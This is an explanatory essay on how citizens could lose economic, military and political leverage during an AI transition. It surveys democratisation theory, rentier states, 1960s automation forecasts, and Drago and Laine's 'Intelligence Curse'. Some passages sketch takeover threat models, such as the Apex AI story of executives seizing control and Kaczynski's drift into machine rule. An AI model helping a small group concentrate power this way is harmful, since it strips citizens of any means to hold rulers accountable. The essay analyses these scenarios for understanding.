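# How citizens lose their leverage in scenarios of the AI transition

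## What citizen leverage is

Citizen leverage is the power of ordinary people to make rulers and owners heed them. Citizens have it when they can withhold something that rulers and owners need, or impose something that rulers and owners want to avoid. Much of it comes from modern states' dependence on their populations for labour, tax revenue and soldiers. Several writers argue that artificial intelligence could end this dependence, because machines would do the work, the companies that own the machines would supply the revenue, and autonomous weapons would replace most of the troops. Their accounts differ widely on how fast this could happen and who would end up with power.

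### Economic, military and political leverage

Citizens' economic leverage comes from their work, taxes and spending, and they usually exert it by striking. Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes two strikes that were partly about automation itself. Hollywood screenwriters stopped work for nearly five months in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from treating AI-generated content as "source material". American dockworkers struck in 2024 for a total ban on automated gates, cranes and lorries, and won protection against fully automated equipment instead. Employers made concessions in both cases because they still needed people to write scripts and move cargo.

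Taxes give citizens a less visible form of leverage. Dorrell puts taxes on employment at just over 67% of US government revenue in 2024, and at 46% in Britain. *Extreme power concentration*, a briefing from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that governments have a selfish reason to look after their people, because healthy and contented people work better, pay more tax and rebel less.

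Military leverage comes from serving in the armed forces and police, or refusing to. A ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd needs them to obey. When part of the French army tried to overthrow Charles de Gaulle in the early 1960s, the attempt failed because conscripts would not obey their immediate superiors (Ingesson, Lindberg et al., *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, 2018). But in Chile in 1973, conscripts helped bring down an elected government.

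Political leverage comes from votes, protest and law. Voters can remove a government, and ministers who expect to face them behave differently long before polling day. But a vote removes a government only if officials count the ballots honestly and the police and army accept the result. If machines take over those jobs, the power of a vote will depend heavily on who instructs the machines.

All of this requires people to act together. An essay on AI and power, *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, puts the point as a rough formula:

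Power ⇔ (Violence OR Work) AND Coordination

Medieval peasants grew all the food, but they were too poor, scattered and illiterate to use this as leverage. Soviet citizens were literate and did all the work, but the state watched and censored every channel they might have used to organise. The formula also implies that people can have jobs without having leverage. If every podcaster, personal chef and fitness instructor went on strike, the state would keep running. So people might keep their jobs after AI takes over factories and freight, and still have nothing to bargain with.

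One objection is that rich countries moved most of their workers into services long ago and did not become dictatorships. The essay answers that the rest of the workforce relies on the leverage of a few vital trades, and that in France, where services make up about 80% of the economy, the remaining fifth can still bring the country to a halt. That may be right, but the claim is awkward, as the essay concedes, because it predicts no visible change until machines have replaced the last lorry drivers and dockers.

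### Why scholars tie leverage to democracy

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) offers a bargaining theory of why nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to poorer people who would use it to tax them. In the theory, a rich minority governs and sets taxes. Most of the time the poor cannot revolt, but occasionally a war or a slump gives them the chance, and the elite then has to offer them something. Money alone may not be enough, because everyone can see that the payments will stop once the danger has passed. The vote is a better offer because it lets the poor set taxes even when they cannot revolt.

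The size of the problem can be worked out from their equations. Let *q* be the chance that revolt is possible in any given period, *T* what a poor person gains per period from full redistribution, and *β* the weight, between 0 and 1, that people give to the next period relative to the present one. For a poor person, the vote is worth more than the elite's best promise by

*β*(1 − *q*)*T* / (1 − *β*)

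which is the present value of all the payments that would lapse in quiet periods. If revolt is always possible, the gap is zero and a promise is as good as a vote. That leads to an odd prediction, that a very well organised working class may get benefits instead of democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson think this happened in Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe and got Bismarck's welfare state decades before it got parliamentary rule. At the other extreme, where revolt is never possible, the elite concedes nothing.

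The historical record supports the theory fairly well. In 1831, after two decades of riots, Earl Grey told the British parliament that he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". Sweden's Conservatives gave way in November 1918, when there was revolution in Russia and Germany and workers were protesting at home. The concessions were also worth having. British taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927.

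Other historians credit Enlightenment ideas, rivalry between parties, or a middle class in search of allies. Acemoglu and Robinson answer that Enlightenment ideas had spread across Europe long before Swedish and German elites acted on them, and that the Conservatives who widened the British electorate in 1867 lost the next election. But they accept that changing values explain most of women's suffrage in Britain. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) independently tested whether the threat of revolution drove extensions of the vote, using revolutionary events in neighbouring countries to gauge how threatened each European government felt between 1820 and 1938. They found robust evidence that it did. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) included the same reasoning in its summary of the work for which Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson won the economics prize.

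The 2000 model assumes that the elite can never take the vote back, which matters a great deal when applying it to AI. Acemoglu and Robinson's later book, *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2005), allows for coups but still treats democracy as hard to reverse, because it brings institutions and habits of involvement with it. The theory is therefore mostly about how people with leverage won their rights. Whether they would keep those rights after losing that leverage is a separate question, and there are few clean historical cases to test it.

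The role of armies is more disputed. Ticchi and Vindigni (2008), in *War and Endogenous Democracy*, argue that a mass army is only effective if conscripts are willing to fight, so rulers had to give them a reason. Ingesson and colleagues tested whether conscription was linked to the vote, using records going back to the early nineteenth century. In countries where some men still lacked the vote, the chance of an extension in a given year was about 1.5% without conscription, 2.3% with conscription in peacetime and 11.9% with conscription in wartime. Conscription had no detectable effect on wider democratic reform, nor did it protect democracies from coups. Rulers therefore seem to have extended the vote more as a reward for service than out of fear of armed men. But the data contain only 47 extensions, so the wartime figure must rest on few cases.

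Citizens' military leverage has already shrunk once. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) followed thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 and found that railways, which armies first used on a large scale in 1859, made it possible to field and feed millions of men. Guided missiles later made such armies less useful, although the evidence for this half of the argument is weaker. Britain, France and the United States have since given up conscription but kept universal suffrage. So the vote can survive the loss of one source of citizen leverage, at least while others remain.

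The rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a source such as oil, is the closest thing to a state that does not need its people's work. In the standard definition, from Beblawi's *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (1987), the income comes largely from abroad and goes straight to the government, and only a few people help to produce it while the rest share or spend it. In the Arab oil states of his time, 2 to 3% of the labour force produced and distributed the oil that made up 60 to 80% of GDP. Governments handed out land, jobs and services and collected almost no tax, and Beblawi thought this made citizens "far less demanding in terms of political participation". In Kuwait, the state allotted each citizen shares in new companies, and people who did not want theirs sold the right to buy them, using their citizenship certificates as proof.

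Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the idea beyond the Middle East using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997, and concluded that oil and mineral wealth tend to make states less democratic. He considered several reasons: low taxes and generous patronage weaken public demands, oil money pays for internal security, and growth based on oil may not bring the social changes that usually accompany rising incomes. Some specialists doubt the tax argument. Ross cites John Waterbury, who found many tax revolts in Middle Eastern history but little sign that they turned into pressure for democracy.

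Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* raises a broader challenge, finding that oil's political damage is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula and that elsewhere oil may even have helped new democracies become stable. Mexico and Indonesia both democratised while they were major producers, and Norway, which is on Ross's list of oil-reliant states, has remained a democracy. The safest reading is that income that doesn't depend on citizens' labour helps rulers who are already unaccountable, but there is much less evidence that it undoes established democracies. The distinction matters because some writers on AI use oil states as their main analogy.

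### Rights without leverage

*Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth* (2005) distinguishes *de jure* power, which comes from the rules, from *de facto* power, which typically goes to groups with greater economic resources. A group can have one without the other for a long time. In the German Empire, every man over 25 could vote, but parliament could not appoint ministers or discuss foreign policy, and landlords controlled the rural vote.

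Something similar could happen to a democracy that no longer needed its voters. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* says such a country might stay liberal out of inertia, but calls this arrangement fragile. 80,000 Hours suggests that elections could also lose their force if AI changes the world so fast that most of the important decisions are made between elections. In both cases the constitution would look the same as before, so the fact that citizens still have the vote would not show that they can still use it to remove anyone from office.

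### The AI terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Definitions vary, and small changes in wording move the expected date by decades. 80,000 Hours cites an earlier survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but a 50% chance of the automation of all human occupations only by 2116. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at almost every mental task.

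An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress that occurs once AI systems do the research that improves AI. It matters for leverage because one company or state might pull far ahead of the others, though progress might also stall and let them catch up.

Aligned AI reliably does what those who direct it intend, while misaligned AI pursues other goals. Alignment alone does not protect citizens, because an army of perfectly aligned drones would obey a commander who was staging a coup.

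The labour share is the fraction of national income paid for human work. It can fall while workers get richer. If an economy triples and the labour share halves, total pay still rises by half. But the country then depends less on its workers, and their economic leverage comes from that dependence. Dorrell reports a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough, and collapse if machines can eventually do everything.

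### Four kinds of document, six questions

The published accounts have different aims, so judging them all by the share of their predictions that come true would favor whichever predicted least. *AI 2027*, a dated story about a fictional AI company, is a forecast and can be wrong about its dates. *The Intelligence Curse* and *Gradual Disempowerment* argue about what follows if AI replaces people. Slow progress does not refute them, but they would be wrong if a society replaced its workers and still listened to those workers. Work on AI-enabled coups mostly lists routes to power, and it fails if it omits an important route or includes an impossible one. *AI 2040: Plan A* is a recommendation, so the test is whether it would work if governments followed it, not whether they do.

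Some documents mix the kinds. The briefing by 80,000 Hours is mostly argument, but it contains a short story about a made-up company, Apex AI, which the organisation labels as an illustration. Nobody should score it in 2029. It can still show how six questions bring out the structure of an account:

1. What starts the loss? In the Apex story, AI learns in 2029 to do AI research as well as human scientists, and an intelligence explosion follows.
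2. What goes first? Public oversight does, when the US government puts all AI development under a classified council of officials and executives. Jobs and the tax base follow by 2032.
3. How long does it take? About six years.
4. Who is needed last? For a while Apex needs the other members of the council, on which it holds three of nine seats. By 2035 its executives and those of one rival could take over without anyone's consent.
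5. Who gains? The executives of those two companies.
6. Can it be reversed? The story offers no way back, because by 2035 nearly everything that people read, and every briefing that officials receive, passes through systems that the executives control.

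## Superfluous people in accounts written before deep learning

The idea that machines could leave most people without bargaining power is about as old as the electronic computer. A mathematician, a car worker, a terrorist and two writers of fiction described versions of it before deep learning, the method behind today's AI, became widely used in the 2010s. Those who gave dates got them badly wrong, but between them the five worked out many of the mechanisms that writers on AI now use.

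### The factory without employees

In August 1949 Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of automatic control), wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers. A large company had asked Wiener for advice on control machinery. He had in mind a small, cheap, fast computer that would take readings from photocells and thermometers and turn shafts, with sensors reporting the shafts' position back to it. Once skilled people had programmed it, the same machine could run almost any process. Wiener thought this would lead to "the factory without employees", and he turned the company down.

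Norbert Wiener guessed that a crisis would come in ten to twenty years. A war could bring mass industrial unemployment within two years, because employers would rush to replace the workers who had gone to fight with machines. Factory workers would lose their jobs first, employers would need programmers for longer, and owners would gain. But workers would lose leverage before they lost their jobs, since anyone who competes with slaves, human or mechanical, "must accept the conditions of work of slave labor".

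Wiener thought the union could still prevent this. It could help make the machines and keep the profits for an organisation that served workers, or it could try to suppress the idea, and he offered to support either course. If Reuther wasn't interested, Wiener would have to find a sympathetic company, but he admitted he knew of none that was both honest enough to trust and strong enough to keep control of the results. According to the essay *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, his approaches to the unions never led to the joint planning he wanted.

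Kurt Vonnegut, who had worked in public relations at General Electric, wrote a novel about the same fear, *Player Piano* (1952), in which one character credits Wiener by name. The change again begins with a war, when managers and engineers learn to run the factories while everyone else is away fighting. Afterwards they don't need the workers back. People with low test scores must choose between the army and a public works corps. They have decent houses and plenty of appliances, and they still elect a president, who reads out whatever his staff give him. Managers and engineers are the last people the system needs, but they can be replaced too, and one engineer designs a device that does his own job.

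In Vonnegut's *Player Piano*, a group of rebels, led partly by disaffected engineers, starts an uprising that collapses almost everywhere. In the one town where the novel shows the uprising, people smash the machines indiscriminately, and within hours some of them are happily repairing a drinks dispenser. The citizens fail partly because the other side is stronger, but also because they like machines and have no plan for living without them.

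### The first people made unnecessary

James Boggs, a Black car worker in Detroit, saw automation arrive while he worked on the factory floor. His book *The American Revolution* (1963), now part of the collection *Pages from a Black Radical's Notebook* (2011), describes workers losing the leverage that strikes gave them before most of them lost their jobs. In the Second World War the plants needed every worker they could get, and workers used unauthorised strikes to win some control over the pace of work, along with the right to smoke and eat on the job. After 1955 the carmakers automated quickly. Machining that had taken 1,800 people at an old Chrysler plant took 596 at a new one. When Chrysler's workers walked out in the autumn of 1961, they told each other the strike could be long, because the company had plenty of cars in storage and didn't need its workers. Boggs thought only people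 in war work, especially on missiles, could be sure that anyone would miss them.

Automation also made it harder for workers to act together. From late 1958, unemployed car workers picketed the plants to protest against overtime, and the union helped the company stop them. Boggs expected the split between employed and unemployed workers to widen. Workers' taxes would fund benefits for the unemployed, and some taxpayers would come to favour letting the unemployed starve. Some of the young would go into the army. Owners would gain, helped by government subsidies for their new machinery.

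*The Negro and Cybernation* (Boggs, 1966) argues that superfluous people would still have power. According to Boggs, Black Americans had always got the jobs that whites no longer wanted. Computers were now eliminating those jobs, so industry would shut out Black workers first and white workers later. But owners could not discipline people outside the factory as they did their workers, so those people would be free to fight in politics over who got the goods that the machines made. Boggs expected them to lead a revolution.

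The sociologist Sidney Willhelm started from nearly the same premise but reached a much darker conclusion. In *Who Needs the Negro?* (1970), he argued that white America had exploited Black people while it needed their labour and would discard them once machines did the work. His precedent was the treatment of Native Americans, since settlers had wanted their land but mostly not their labour. He raised the possibility of genocide in the title of a later article, "The Economic Demise of Blacks in America: A Prelude to Genocide?" (1986).

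Boggs thought that useless people would be dangerous to their rulers, while Willhelm thought they would be disposable. Under Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of why elites concede the vote, which of them is right should depend on whether people can still credibly threaten revolt. The record of the following decades is mixed. Black Americans won the Voting Rights Act in 1965 while, by Boggs's account, industry was shutting them out, which suggests that political leverage can grow as economic leverage shrinks. But unemployment among Black workers in Detroit was 9.8% in 1970, compared with 6.9% for the whole city, and by 1980 it was twice the city's average. Machines were only one cause, since companies also moved plants elsewhere and many employers discriminated in hiring.

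### The Triple Revolution and the jobs that did not disappear

Boggs and the chemist Linus Pauling belonged to the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, which sent a memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson in March 1964. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", meaning computers combined with self-regulating machines. The memorandum's central claim, as quoted in Modern Age's *To get the whole world out of bed*, was that cybernation had produced "a system of almost unlimited productive capacity which requires progressively less human labor".

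Since most people got their income from jobs, a shortage of jobs would leave them unable to buy what the machines made. The committee thought this had already begun, and that the government could solve the problem by guaranteeing everyone an adequate income. Monthly Review's *Beyond Automation* (1964), a radical reply, accepted the diagnosis but held that capitalism could not solve the problem. The committee's memorandum says little about who would gain power, and treats the loss of income as a fault in the economy that a well-advised government would want to fix.

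Unemployment gave some cause for alarm. It had reached 7% in the early 1960s, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* (2013). In *Cybernation and Human Rights* (1968), Robert Theobald, an economist whose ideas shaped the memorandum, put the 1963 rate at 17% for teenagers and 27% for Black teenagers. He expected more unemployment in the years ahead.

Unemployment fell instead, from 5.2% in 1964 to 3.5% in 1969, the last of Wiener's twenty years, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Civilian employment grew from about 69 million to 78 million over the same period, and to nearly 137 million by 2000. The share of adults who had a job or wanted one also rose, from 59% in 1964 to 67% in 2000, so people had not simply stopped looking for work. The share rose mainly because more women took paid work.

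Even factory employment held up better than forecast. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* quotes an estimate that more than a million factory workers lost their jobs to the first wave of automation, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union. But other factories were hiring, and the total number of US manufacturing jobs kept rising until 1979. Manufacturing's share of payroll jobs did fall, from 28% in 1960 to 13% in 2000, because services grew much faster.

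The forecasts were wrong because much of the unemployment in the early 1960s came from weak spending. According to Commentary's *Automation and the State*, the president's Council of Economic Advisers argued at the time that more investment and consumer demand would help displaced workers most. Congress cut taxes in 1964, spending on the Vietnam War rose, and the jobs came back. In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, which Congress set up in 1964, found that productivity was growing by about 3.2% a year, up from 2% before World War II, but blamed persistent unemployment on demand that had not kept pace.

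Boggs could have answered this by pointing to the war, since he had already described war contracts as a way to prop up employment and the army as a place to put jobless young men. The war did help employment, but the armed forces grew by less than a million between 1964 and 1968, while civilian employment grew by more than six million and kept growing after the troops came home.

The forecasters also overestimated the machines. Boggs wrote in 1963 that an engineer could talk his ideas into a tape recorder, which would feed them to a computer that turned them into a design, with no need for three draftsmen. No computer of the time could do this. Much of what managers called automation sped up a few tasks and left people to do the rest, often at a higher speed. One car worker in the mid-1950s complained that automation had brought him unemployment and overwork at the same time. The number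 of clerks rose as offices adopted computers.

Whether displaced workers would find new jobs again depends on which part of the explanation matters more. Governments can still deal with a shortage of spending. But displaced workers in the 1960s also found jobs because there was plenty of work that people could do and machines could not, and rising incomes created demand for it. If AI can do both the old jobs and the new ones, extra spending may just buy more machine work. Boggs compared workers to mules. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 but about 3 million in 1960, even though the economy had grown enormously, because engines could do nearly everything the animals had done.

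People are different in some ways, because they own property and vote, and some customers will always want a human nurse or priest. Still, the failure of the 1960s forecasts is only weak evidence about machines that can learn most kinds of work, and much better evidence that people close to a new technology can misjudge its speed by decades.

Boggs was more accurate about leverage than about jobs. He thought that American unions could go no further, and their membership fell from around a third of employees in the mid-1950s to about 13% in 2000. Economists disagree over how much of the decline technology caused, because labour law and foreign competition changed too. But the decline happened during a long boom in employment, so workers can lose organised bargaining power even when more of them have jobs than ever.

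### Rule by an elite or by machines

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought a different version of the argument to a wide audience. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) reproduces a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over seventeen years. Joy had read the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and been disturbed by it. He called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane, but saw enough merit in the reasoning to feel he had to confront it.

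Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people, so nobody needs to work. In one of the two cases he considers, the machines make all their own decisions. People let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, without anyone deliberately handing over power or the machines seizing it. Eventually society becomes too complicated for humans to run, and people depend on the machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide".

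In the other case, a few people keep control. The average man might control his own car or computer, but a tiny elite controls the large systems. Kaczynski thought this was already true in the decades before 2000, but he expected the elite to gain better techniques for controlling the masses and to stop needing their work. A ruthless elite might kill everyone else. A gentler one might reduce the birth rate until the others died out, or keep them fed, healthy and occupied with hobbies, like domestic animals.

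The two cases call for different remedies. Stronger courts and elections might restrain an elite, but they would do little good if judges and ministers could no longer understand the decisions they were approving. The cases also may not stay separate, because an elite that relies on machines better than itself at everything could become as dependent on them as everyone else. Kaczynski does not explain why this wouldn't happen. He also gives no dates and does not say how members of the elite would settle their own quarrels.

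Joy found support for the gloomy view in the work of Hans Moravec, a leading roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In Moravec's account, robot-run industries compete with each other for matter, energy and space, and bid up prices until human beings cannot afford to live. This requires no malice or political decision. Moravec thought that governments could tax the robots' output and support people in style, "perhaps for a long while". But such a government would depend on the robot industries for its revenue and would need very little from its citizens.

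### Two endings and four futures

Marshall Brain's *Manna* (2003) is a story about what that government might do. A cheap computer chip lets robots see, and within a year hundreds of manufacturers are showing robots that cook, clean, build and drive. Soon shops and restaurants replace staff as fast as they can. About half of American workers had been in low-paid service jobs. The narrator keeps his job longer because he is a teacher who has become an administrator, but eventually the software dismisses him too. It then calculates that he cannot pay his rent and sends two robots to escort him to a bus.

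The bus takes him to welfare housing. Each building is a windowless brown cube built for 76,800 people, and the government is doubling that number by adding bunk beds. The food is fine and the robots are polite, but the robots turn back residents who walk too far. Brain is unusually clear about why nobody can resist. Elections continue, but only candidates with rich supporters get on the ballot. The state covered public places with cameras and microphones after a series of terrorist scares, so the police can arrest people who merely discuss a protest. Because robots guard everything, the rich no longer need anyone else's consent, and the angry outsiders Boggs described would have no way to threaten anyone.

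In the other ending, the narrator moves to a community in Australia whose members all own equal shares in its robots and resources. He gets in because his father bought him a share years earlier. This is close to what Wiener suggested to Reuther, which was to acquire the machines while you still have something to buy them with. It does not help the people left in the cubes. The community also connects its members' nervous systems to a computer network, which can disable anyone who turns violent. Brain presents the network as a marvellous convenience and treats rather lightly the question of who controls it, though the residents' freedom depends on the answer.

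Peter Frase, an editor at the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, set out the possibilities more systematically in *Four Futures*, a 2011 essay that he expanded into a book in 2016. He assumes near-total automation and varies whether resources are abundant or scarce and whether society is equal or hierarchical. If society is equal, abundance leads to what he calls communism, in which people do as they like, and scarcity leads to socialism, in which people share the burden of living within ecological limits.

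In the scenario of abundance and hierarchy, which Frase calls rentism, owners use patents and copyrights to charge for things that would otherwise be nearly free. Ordinary people keep a little leverage because owners still need customers, and customers soon run short if hardly anyone is paid. In the scenario of scarcity and hierarchy, there is not enough for everyone to live as the rich do, and the rich no longer need workers. They retreat behind walls and may eventually decide to get rid of the poor, which Frase calls exterminism.

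Frase describes his method as a kind of social science fiction, so it would be unfair to expect dates. The grid's main weakness is that hierarchy is one of its inputs, so it shows what a powerful minority might do with full automation, but not how automation would help that minority win or keep power. Frase believes political struggle will settle this, which is reasonable, but he leaves open whether people without work would have much leverage in that struggle. His rentism scenario also assumes that owners must sell to the public, when they might instead trade with each other or have the machines make what they want.

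### What the accounts of the 2020s kept and added

Many of these ideas returned once AI systems could write and reason. *The Intelligence Curse* takes up the fear that rulers will neglect people whose work they don't need, and uses oil states to explain why. *Gradual Disempowerment* develops Kaczynski's idea of a slow drift into dependence and Moravec's point about competition, but gives much more attention to how economies, cultures and states affect one another. Writers on AI-enabled coups share Brain's worry about machines that guard a regime, and also ask how a small group would get control of those machines, which *Manna* never explains. Proposals for a citizen's dividend, a regular payment to everyone from the proceeds of AI, revive the Triple Revolution's guaranteed income and Wiener's hope that workers could share in the machines' profits.

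The largest addition in later scenarios is the intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good described one in 1965, but the early writers on superfluous workers made almost no use of the idea. They expected machines to spread from factory to factory over years or decades, with many owners sharing the gains. In an intelligence explosion, citizens could lose their political leverage while most of them still had jobs.

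In Wiener's account, assembly-line workers lose their jobs first, and in Brain's, burger restaurant workers do. Newer accounts tend to start with office workers, because AI has since advanced faster at programming, writing and research than at physical work. The first people to become unnecessary would then be richer and better connected than Boggs's car workers, which may help them get laws passed in time. But few of them belong to unions, and they have little experience of striking.

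## The Intelligence Curse

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies look after ordinary people mainly because people's work makes them money, and will stop once AI does that work more cheaply. In their scenario, this happens without a coup. Employers replace their staff to keep up with competitors, and governments lose interest in schools because educated workers no longer bring in much tax.

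In an earlier essay, "Is Democracy a Fad?" (2021), Ben Garfinkel pointed out that democracy has been rare for most of history and suggested that automation could remove some of the conditions that let it spread. Drago and Laine add a detailed account of how companies would replace people, and use oil states to predict how governments would treat citizens they no longer need.

### Pyramid replacement

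The story begins in 2030, when a chief executive might have to choose between keeping the company's junior staff and replacing them with a new AI system. The system does any task 20% faster and 10% better than they do. Running it costs $10,000 a year for each job it does, at least 80% less than an employee. Unlike laptops, which also made office workers more productive, it can take an assignment in plain English and do the work. After a year's trial, it performs better when people leave it alone. An executive who keeps the junior staff out of loyalty will lose business to competitors that replace theirs.

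Drago and Laine don't expect most companies to sack everyone at once, because mass layoffs look bad and new systems have faults. But a large company takes on new people at the bottom every year to replace those who leave or win promotion, so it can shrink simply by hiring fewer of them. Since an organisation chart is shaped like a pyramid, they call the process pyramid replacement. It has six stages:

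1. The company hires fewer people for entry-level jobs.
2. It stops hiring at entry level and cuts hiring for the junior jobs just above.
3. A recession or a bad quarter prompts it to lay off the lowest ranks, and managers, most of whom now supervise more AI systems than people, begin to lose their jobs too.
4. AI does almost every job in the company.
5. Only the top executives are left, and they direct a huge number of AI systems.
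6. Some boards decide that the executives are worse at running the company than AI is, and replace them as well.

Drago and Laine call the sixth stage their most speculative. They think good judgement and local knowledge might keep human chief executives competitive for years. Regulation, unions and sceptical investors could slow the earlier stages. Software engineers are more exposed than people whose work depends on prestige or personal relationships, and manual workers are safer until robots improve.

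Workers would lose leverage almost invisibly in the first two stages. A graduate who cannot find a job has no labor to withhold, and existing staff have no obvious reason to strike over people they never met. The figures on entry-level hiring up to late 2026 are mixed and fit more than one explanation. Hiring fewer juniors would also be a gamble for companies, because future managers learn the business in junior jobs. If AI stopped improving around stage three, experienced staff would be scarce and could demand a great deal.

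Drago and Laine reject the usual reply that displaced workers will find new and better jobs. They cite a model by Korinek and Suh, in which wages can collapse under full automation, and the researcher Matthew Barnett. Barnett argues that pay could fall because machines would greatly increase the supply of labour, owners of scarce things such as land could take a growing share of income, and human workers need food, which machines don't. He puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125. Drago and Laine are more certain of their own forecast that traditional office work is unlikely to survive.

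### Why money would beat talent

Drago and Laine think money will matter more after AGI, not less as some people expect, because at present it is surprisingly bad at buying good work. It is hard to recognise a brilliant physicist without knowing a lot of physics. Brilliant people are also rare, and many care more about a discipline or a mission than about pay. That is why investors with billions compete to fund start-ups that consist of a few people and an idea.

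AI would let anyone with enough money get skilled work done without having to find, assess and persuade talented people. A buyer could run as many copies of the best AI system for research as the available computers allowed, and would know in advance how well it worked. An investment fund could launch hundreds of AI-run companies without looking for founders.

People who start with nothing would then lose their main way to get ahead. Drago and Laine expect people to lose the chance to make their name in the sciences early, since AI learns fastest where it can check its answers, and they doubt that any human thinker could stand out among so many machine-made ideologies. Politics might stay open for longer because most voters probably want human politicians. But those who already owned a lot when AI replaced labour would keep their advantage, and their grandchildren might explain the family's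 position with "my uncle was technical staff at OpenAI". The ranking of countries could become fixed as well. Rich states admit immigrants largely for their labour, so a person's country of birth would matter even more than it does now.

Drago and Laine doubt that governments could simply share out the wealth. They cite *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality in which every large reduction came with total war, revolution, state collapse or a pandemic.

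This is a more convincing account of how ambitious people lose their chances than of how most citizens lose their leverage. Few people found companies or transform a scientific field, but dockers and conscripts have forced concessions without exceptional abilities. The argument also depends on money being able to buy the best AI. If the companies that build the strongest systems kept them for their own use, rich people outside those companies would fall behind too.

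### What a general strike would cost

According to Drago and Laine, rulers invest in people because people bring in revenue and can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or revolting. In *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?*, their short version for general readers in TIME, they call work "most people's primary bargaining chip".

A budget with invented numbers shows how that chip could lose its value. Suppose a state collects 100 billion crowns a year. Let *W* be the part that comes from taxes on wages and on what workers buy, *P* the part that comes from taxes on company profits, and *k* the share of those profits that disappears when everyone stops working. A general strike that lasts one month then costs the state

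(*W* + *kP*) / 12

| Invented figures, in billions of crowns | Before AI | AI that needs human technicians | AI that runs without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages and workers' spending (*W*) | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Taxes on company profits (*P*) | 20 | 90 | 90 |
| Share of profits lost in a strike (*k*) | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Cost to the state of a one-month strike | 8.2 | 7.6 | 1.6 |

When revenue moves from wages to AI profits, the cost of the strike barely changes as long as the machines need people to keep them running, but the leverage shifts to those people. In the middle column, the technicians who look after the data centres and power stations account for nearly all the damage, and a government could buy them off for much less than it would take to satisfy a whole workforce. The cost of the strike falls sharply only in the last column, where production continues without workers.

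The same budget shows why the state might neglect its schools. Suppose a training programme costs 1 billion crowns a year and raises wages by 5%, and that taxes on wages and spending rise in proportion. Before AI, the programme brings in an extra 4 billion a year, so even a selfish ruler would pay for it. After AI, it brings in only half a billion, which is less than it costs.

Drago and Laine propose watching where states get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average state's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. When other countries' budgets look more like these, they write, "you'll know the intelligence curse is taking hold". But this measure would flag Norway, and as the middle column suggests, it could flag a country that some workers could still bring to a halt.

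A common objection is that people will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine agree that parents will want them, but ask who will pay for the schools. They raise the same question about cafés and every other business that relies on customers with wages to spend. Peter Frase's rentism scenario leaves ordinary people some leverage as customers. Drago and Laine think this leverage would be temporary, because AI companies, landlords, energy firms and governments could trade with each other, and the very rich could spend their money on projects such as settling Mars.

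A basic income would keep people fed, and a state whose economy had grown several times over could probably afford one. But the money would come largely from taxing AI companies, and a state that taxed them heavily might fall behind its rivals. Drago and Laine show how much such competition can matter with a case from *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 study of how technology shapes states. Bronze weapons were excellent but bronze was scarce, so small elites who fought from chariots dominated everyone. Iron was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population, and as mass infantry replaced the charioteers, power spread and inequality fell. AI could concentrate power as bronze did if only a few states and companies can afford the best systems.

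Rivalry between states would not necessarily end welfare spending, since even states at war have usually kept some. Drago and Laine accept that people might live in comfort without any power, but they worry about how long that comfort would last if it depended entirely on the goodwill of others.

### One to five years, or until 2040

In an earlier essay, Drago put the chance of AGI within twenty years at more than 90% and expected it much sooner. He thought that once AI was widely available and was better, cheaper, faster and more reliable than people at most economic activity, society would be locked into the outcome within one to five years. He offered no calculation for this range. If he is right, the change could happen between two elections, and people might not understand what they had lost until they no longer had the means to get it back.

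Laine's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* imagines the change year by year. By the end of 2025, would-be lawyers and analysts find it harder to get hired, because employers expect to need fewer juniors and would rather not hire people than fire them later. AI then learns to write most software, and the price of a simple app falls to a few dollars by 2027. But the big technology companies employ more people for a while, partly to manage the new products and partly because managers like having large teams. Around 2028, most competent organisations stop hiring technical staff. By the same year, automated filters in China check almost every digital message and pass anything suspicious to an AI that understands politics as well as a graduate does, which would make it very hard to organise a strike or a protest. In the early 2030s, people still make the important decisions in companies and governments,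 but they delegate more and more of them to AI.

Some of the technical guesses in Laine's story have held up well. There, AI easily wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, in 2025 or 2026, and systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. But progress in mathematics is weak evidence of whether citizens are losing leverage, and most of the story's political events are still in the future.

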